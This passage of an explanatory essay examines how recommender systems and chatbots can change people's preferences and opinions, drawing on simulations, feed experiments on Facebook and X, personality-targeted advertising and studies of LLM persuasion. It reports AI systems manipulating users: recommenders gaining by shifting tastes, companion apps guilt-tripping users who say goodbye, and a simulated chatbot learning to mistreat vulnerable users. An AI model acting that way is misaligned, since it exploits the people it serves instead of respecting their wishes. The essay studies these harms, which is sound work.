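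The 2022 simulation treated a change in users' tastes as safer the closer it was to what would happen under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin agree that a system should be penalised for causing the wrong kind of change, but they reject this measure. If a woman asks a music service to help her enjoy opera, she wants a change that random songs would probably never produce, so the system would be penalised for helping her. They think a system has to learn which changes its users would welcome.

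They add that people have preferences about how their preferences change. The woman may be glad to come to love opera by listening to it and reading about it, but not by having the service play it quietly while she tries to sleep. She might end up with the same tastes either way, so asking only whether she likes them would miss the difference.

If a system can change someone, we have to decide which version of that person should judge the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one counts as +100. If each theory is scored by how Bob feels when he sees it, showing him H of them is worth −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive once H reaches 3. Bob would have rejected all of them before he was converted, but afterward he would approve of them all,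 including the first.

The 2024 paper compares eight ways of choosing the judge. The table applies them to the ten clips, using the chance that the viewer clicks a clip as the measure of how much he values it, and assuming that he would see calm clips without the system.

| Who judges | What the system shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer as he is at each step | Outrage (7.6 against 5) | It pays to change him |
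| The viewer as he is at the end | Outrage (8 against 5) | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| The viewer as he was at the start | Calm (5 against 4) | He can't outgrow his old preferences |
| The viewer as he would have been without the system | Calm (5 against 4) | The system can't help him develop in better ways |
| The viewer at each step, if the system doesn't alter how his tastes develop | Calm | The system may have to do nothing |
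| The viewer at the current step only | Calm | It still allows clickbait |
| One version of him that someone has chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every version he could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Calm | The system may have to do nothing |

Six of the eight can favour calm clips here, but none works in every case. The starting self is not always a safe judge, as the paper shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if that makes him unhappy. A system that served this ambition would push him into a life he came to hate, and then keep him there because his earlier self had wanted it.

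Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct answer, but note that people often help one another acceptably without one. This may be partly because we consider how a change came about as well as who approves of it. Bob's conversion seems wrong largely because it rests on falsehoods, and a good history lesson could change his politics just as much without seeming wrong. Sharma and colleagues likewise judge harm by whether someone's beliefs are accurate and whether his judgments and actions fit his own values, rather than by a change in behaviour alone.

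This works less well for tastes, since a liking for quarrels is neither true nor false. For the midnight viewer, it seems more useful to ask whether he approves of the change, both before and after it happens, and whether he could still reverse it. Small children can't approve beforehand, which is one reason we hold their parents and teachers responsible for what they come to want.

### What happened on real feeds

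Simulations can show that an incentive exists, but measuring how much feeds change people requires experiments with real users. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the results, the change greatly altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

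That counts against the strongest claims about feeds. But the experiment tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm they have already been using. If years of algorithmic feeds had changed what people thought, a chronological feed might not change it back. In the ten-clip example, the viewer still likes outrage after the system that made him like it is gone.

The 2023 experiment on X could test the effect of switching feeds in both directions, because about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed. The table shows the differences in opinions and behaviour, in percentage points, between people assigned to switch feeds and people assigned to keep the feed they had.

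| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. On the combined questions about policies and current events, people who switched the algorithm on were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. By the rough conversion used earlier for tweets, a random person from that group would be more conservative than a random person from the comparison group about 53 times in 100. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other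 side.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions about current issues may change within weeks, while political identities may take much longer to change.

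This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but the size of the effects is uncertain. The figure for the Trump investigations could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may react differently from other users. The feed experiments measured political opinions, which are a small part of what people want.

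Above all, neither experiment shows that a system learned to change people because it gained by doing so. X's algorithm might promote conservative activists because their posts get replies, and the change in opinions might be a side effect that brings X no extra engagement. The cause may not matter much to a user whose opinions have changed, but it matters for prediction, because a system that gains from changing people should do it more effectively as it improves, while a side effect could grow or shrink.

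Many systems in use also plan only a short way ahead. The ranking formulas described at the start add up predicted reactions to one post at a time, like the system that showed ten calm clips. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally worked this way but that companies were increasingly optimising long-term engagement. Short-term planning makes a system less likely to run what looks like a deliberate campaign to change people's tastes, but it doesn't prevent the accidental changes or the selection between versions described above. It is less reassuring for chatbots, because a single flattering reply can earn a good rating immediately.

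A more direct test would randomly assign people to one of two feeds with the same stock of clips, one that maximises the chance of the next click and one that plans weeks ahead. Researchers would ask people what they want before and after, and each time let them choose from the whole stock without any ranking. If people using the feed that plans ahead had moved further towards the clips that get the most clicks, especially if they had said beforehand that they didn't want to, the result would be much closer to the ten-clip example than anything yet measured on a real feed.

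## How much influence does knowing a person add?

The betting company's midnight offer would tempt some people even if the company knew nothing about them. It tempts the midnight viewer more because the company knows when he is weak, and only that extra temptation comes from knowing him. If nearly all of the offer's effect came from the size of the free bet, the company could delete his record and the offer would still tempt him almost as much.

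Persuaders draw on knowledge of people in general, such as that most of us find it rude to leave a question unanswered, and on knowledge of a particular person, such as that this man bets after midnight. To measure what the personal knowledge adds, researchers have to compare the message chosen for him with the best message they could have sent to anyone:

gain from knowing a person = effect of the message chosen for him − effect of the best single message for everyone

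In an invented example, a poor advert gets 50 people in 1,000 to bet, the company's best single advert gets 80, and adverts tailored to each person get 90. The tailored adverts get 40 more people to bet than the poor one does, but 30 of those come from having found a good advert and only 10 from knowing the individuals. The comparison must also use the same sort of people for each advert, because a company that shows an advert only to keen gamblers will record more bets even if the advert changes nobody's mind.

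### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field evidence, which comes from three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, which are a rough guide to personality, but not by personality itself. For instance, liking the television series *Stargate* suggested that someone was an introvert, and liking a page called "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert.

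The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advert written for their own personality type were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw one written for the opposite type. The second campaign offered a crossword app to 84,000 people who were high or low in openness to experience, roughly a taste for novelty. Matching the advert to their openness made them 1.31 times as likely to install it.

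Both figures compare the right advert with the wrong one. But an advertiser with no personality data would try both and send everyone the more successful one. The counts that Matz and colleagues published let us work out how well she would have done.

| Campaign | Advert written for | Response from that group | Response from the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases per 100,000 women | Introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
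| | Extraverts | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Crossword app, installs per 1,000 people | Low openness | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| | High openness | 4.8 | 4.1 |

If the retailer had shown every woman the introverts' advert, it would have sold to about 13.6 in 100,000. With adverts matched to personality, it sold to 15.1. Knowing the women's personalities added about 1.5 purchases per 100,000, a gain of 11 percent, compared with 54 percent in the headline comparison. Even that gain depends on the difference between 117 purchases by extraverts in one condition and 90 in another, which could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advert for people low in openness did at least as well as the other advert with both groups, so personality data added nothing.

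These figures may understate what an advertiser could achieve, because the researchers knew only one Like about each person. The third campaign offered a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience, and a soothing advert led to 1.15 times as many installs as the company's usual excited one. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that the soothing advert wasn't just better for everyone, but the campaign showed both adverts to the same kind of people, so it doesn't help to settle how much influence knowing a person adds.

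In 2018, Dean Eckles and two colleagues raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned people to adverts at random. Its software shows each advert to the users it predicts will respond, so the matched and mismatched adverts may have reached different women. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers accepted that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

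In the beauty campaign, women clicked on matched and mismatched adverts at the same rate, about 0.33 percent, and the difference appeared only in what they bought after reaching the retailer's site. The matched adverts may have made women keener to buy, or Facebook may have shown those adverts to women who were already keener.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) confirms the problem with a test on a major advertising platform, where different adverts reached different mixes of users even while the test was running. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, report that advertisers can reduce the problem enough to make useful comparisons, though several of these researchers work for Meta. If delivery explains part of the beauty retailer's extra sales, Facebook's knowledge of individuals still produced that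 part, but by finding women who were ready to buy rather than by changing anyone's mind.

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem, but they usually measure what people say about adverts. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people read an iPhone advert that a language model had written for extraverts. Those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), people rated how persuasive they found political adverts. The paper defends this method with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated only moderately (0.41) with attitudes or intentions.

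*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes further experiments with political adverts that again either matched or didn't match people's openness. The matched adverts were still more persuasive when people were warned about the targeting. If that result holds outside surveys, disclosure alone won't protect people from this kind of targeting.

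### A debater with a profile

Conversation gives a persuader more chances to use personal information. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents received personal information about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. Each condition had 150 debates.

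People who debated GPT-4 when it had a profile of them had 81.7 percent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without a profile. When GPT-4 had no profile, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a person had a 50 percent chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the chance would be about 65 percent after debating GPT-4 with a profile and 55 percent after debating it without one.

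These results imply that the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.817 / 1.213 = 1.5). That estimate is imprecise because each condition had 150 debates. The margin around the 81.7 percent figure alone runs from 26 to 161 percent. Human debaters with the same kind of information did no better than those without it, and if anything slightly worse, so knowing something about a person adds influence only if the persuader can work out how to use it.

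### Profiles compared with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a far smaller gain in a much larger set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

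The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave some models the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on past conversations labelled with the participants' views, age, gender, party and similar details. They also used such details to help choose between possible replies. The table compares the average gain from all three methods with the gains from other changes.

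| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Use information about the person | 0.43 |
| Choose replies by predicted persuasiveness, in models from the big developers | 0.63 |
| Use a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choose replies by predicted persuasiveness, in open-source models | 2.32 |
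| Hold a conversation, instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Use a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information increased the effect by about a twentieth. The experiments had more than ninety times as many participants as the debates with GPT-4, so they deserve more weight as evidence about political opinions, although the two projects used different formats and measures.

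Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness works much like ranking a feed. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. The predictor is a model of an audience because it learned from other people's conversations, so it could help persuade a stranger. For open-source models, it added more than five times as much influence as knowing the individual did.

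But the models without a profile could still read everything the person typed, and the predictor also took account of the conversation so far. If a man wrote that he opposed a new tax because his mother was ill and short of money, any of the models could respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation in which people already explain themselves. People don't explain themselves to a feed, so a profile might add more there.

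The number of factual claims best predicted how persuasive a conversation would be. Across the different instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. Telling the models to appeal to listeners' moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, worked less well than simply telling the models to be persuasive. The claims were also less accurate when the models made more of them. For the newer GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate under other instructions, compared with 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on information.

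### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare, let them choose the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

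Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers changed opinions by 6.9 points, debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, these debaters changed opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

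Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3p, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6p.

Nothing in the account of these experiments suggests that the models won by knowing their listeners. The persuaders and listeners were strangers, and the researchers mention no personal profiles among the models' advantages. In the opinion experiments, the researchers told the models to focus on information, and a model presumably learned about a person only from what that person typed.

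Speed and quantity explain the result better. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to about the same length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

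A speaker who doesn't know a listener may partly make up for it by offering many arguments, where a friend who knew him well might need only one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may raise the chance that a listener hears the one he is most open to, though their data can't separate this from other explanations. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of influencing a particular listener. The chance that at least one influences him would then be 46 percent with 12 claims and 85 percent with 37.

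Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and some respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied this on six apps, including Character.ai and Talkie. A language model posed as a human user and chatted with each app. After the app had replied four times, the model sent an ordinary farewell, such as a remark about logging off. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

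One type of reply suggests that leaving will hurt the companion. Another presses the user with questions, and a third ignores the goodbye. If the midnight viewer types that he is going to bed, his companion might reply that it has been waiting all day to tell him something.

These tactics don't need a personal profile. The apps produced these replies after four exchanges with a simulated user, so the exercise shows what the apps do but not how real people respond. If the tactics work, it is because people in general dislike hurting others and feel they should answer a question, and because a goodbye shows exactly when someone is about to leave. The chatbots that tried to win political arguments supplied facts, which a listener could at least check, but a companion that claims to feel abandoned gives the user no information about whether he should go to sleep.

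### What one conversation leaves out

All these persuasion experiments used brief contact, and their effects faded. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people who had talked to Claude were no longer detectably more generous. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

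Repeated conversations could make up for this. If 40 percent of an effect survives each month, and a monthly conversation always adds as much as the first, the total just after each conversation will approach 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the first effect. Later conversations may add less if people get bored or have already heard the arguments, or more if they come to trust the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

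The profiles were also thin. A man's age, party and opinion of a tax are very little information compared with what he might tell a chatbot over six months, or the hundreds of thousands of reactions a short-video app can record. A companion chatbot that remembered his daughter's name could mention her when he tried to log off. Researchers could test the effect of such memory by randomly turning it off for some of an app's long-standing users and comparing how long each group stays after saying goodbye.

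Most of these experiments personalised the content of a message but not its timing, while the betting company's most useful fact about the midnight viewer is a time of day. Experiments on political opinions may also be a poor guide to temptation, since the factual claims in political messages are unlikely to keep anyone awake. To test the company's knowledge, researchers could send everyone the same offer, with one random group receiving it at the single hour that works best overall and another at each person's own weakest hour. They would then count the bets that people still wanted in the morning separately from those they regretted.

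A feed also determines what comes before and after a message, which alternatives are left out, and what is shown next if the first clip fails. The experiments on X and Facebook described in the last section changed the whole feed, but they compared algorithmic order with chronological order, so they don't show how much of the effect came from knowing each user. A platform could measure this by giving a random group a feed of whatever is popular with everyone and comparing its effects with those of the personalized feed. A European rule requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, so some of the necessary software already exists.

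### Small effects on millions of people

An effect too small to notice in any one person can still matter to a company or a country. A calculation using real rates from the beauty campaign illustrates this.

Suppose an online casino runs 100 different adverts in a year, each reaching the same 50 million people, and personality matching adds as many bets as it added purchases for the beauty retailer.

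| Matched adverts compared with | Extra bets per 100,000 people | Extra bets per advert | Extra bets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched adverts | 5.3 | 2,650 | 265,000 |
| The best single advert for everyone | 1.5 | 750 | 75,000 |

In the second row, which measures what the casino gains by knowing people, one advert raises a person's chance of betting from about 13.6 to 15.1 in 100,000. Nobody could detect that increase in an individual. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about ten million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A large platform can run an experiment that size in an ordinary week, but a university can't, so outside researchers would struggle to detect the increase at all.

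The calculation assumes that the hundredth advert works as well as the first, which is doubtful, and that a rate for cosmetics carries over to gambling, which nobody has shown. It also treats the beauty campaign's differences as effects of matching, though delivery or chance may explain them.

Small effects on many people can also add up in politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. In a constituency of two million voters with a majority of 10,000, the result would change if just over one voter in 400 switched from the winner to the runner-up. But rival campaigns can buy the same tools, so their efforts may partly cancel out, whereas no campaign of equal size urges people to stop betting or watching late at night.

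An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that personal information moved everyone by that much, or that it moved one person in fifty by 21.5 points and no one else. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to treat 2 percent of users badly while behaving well towards the rest. A casino that could identify such people among its customers could make nearly all its money from them. But if an experiment reported only the average effect, the casino's knowledge of them would look almost worthless.
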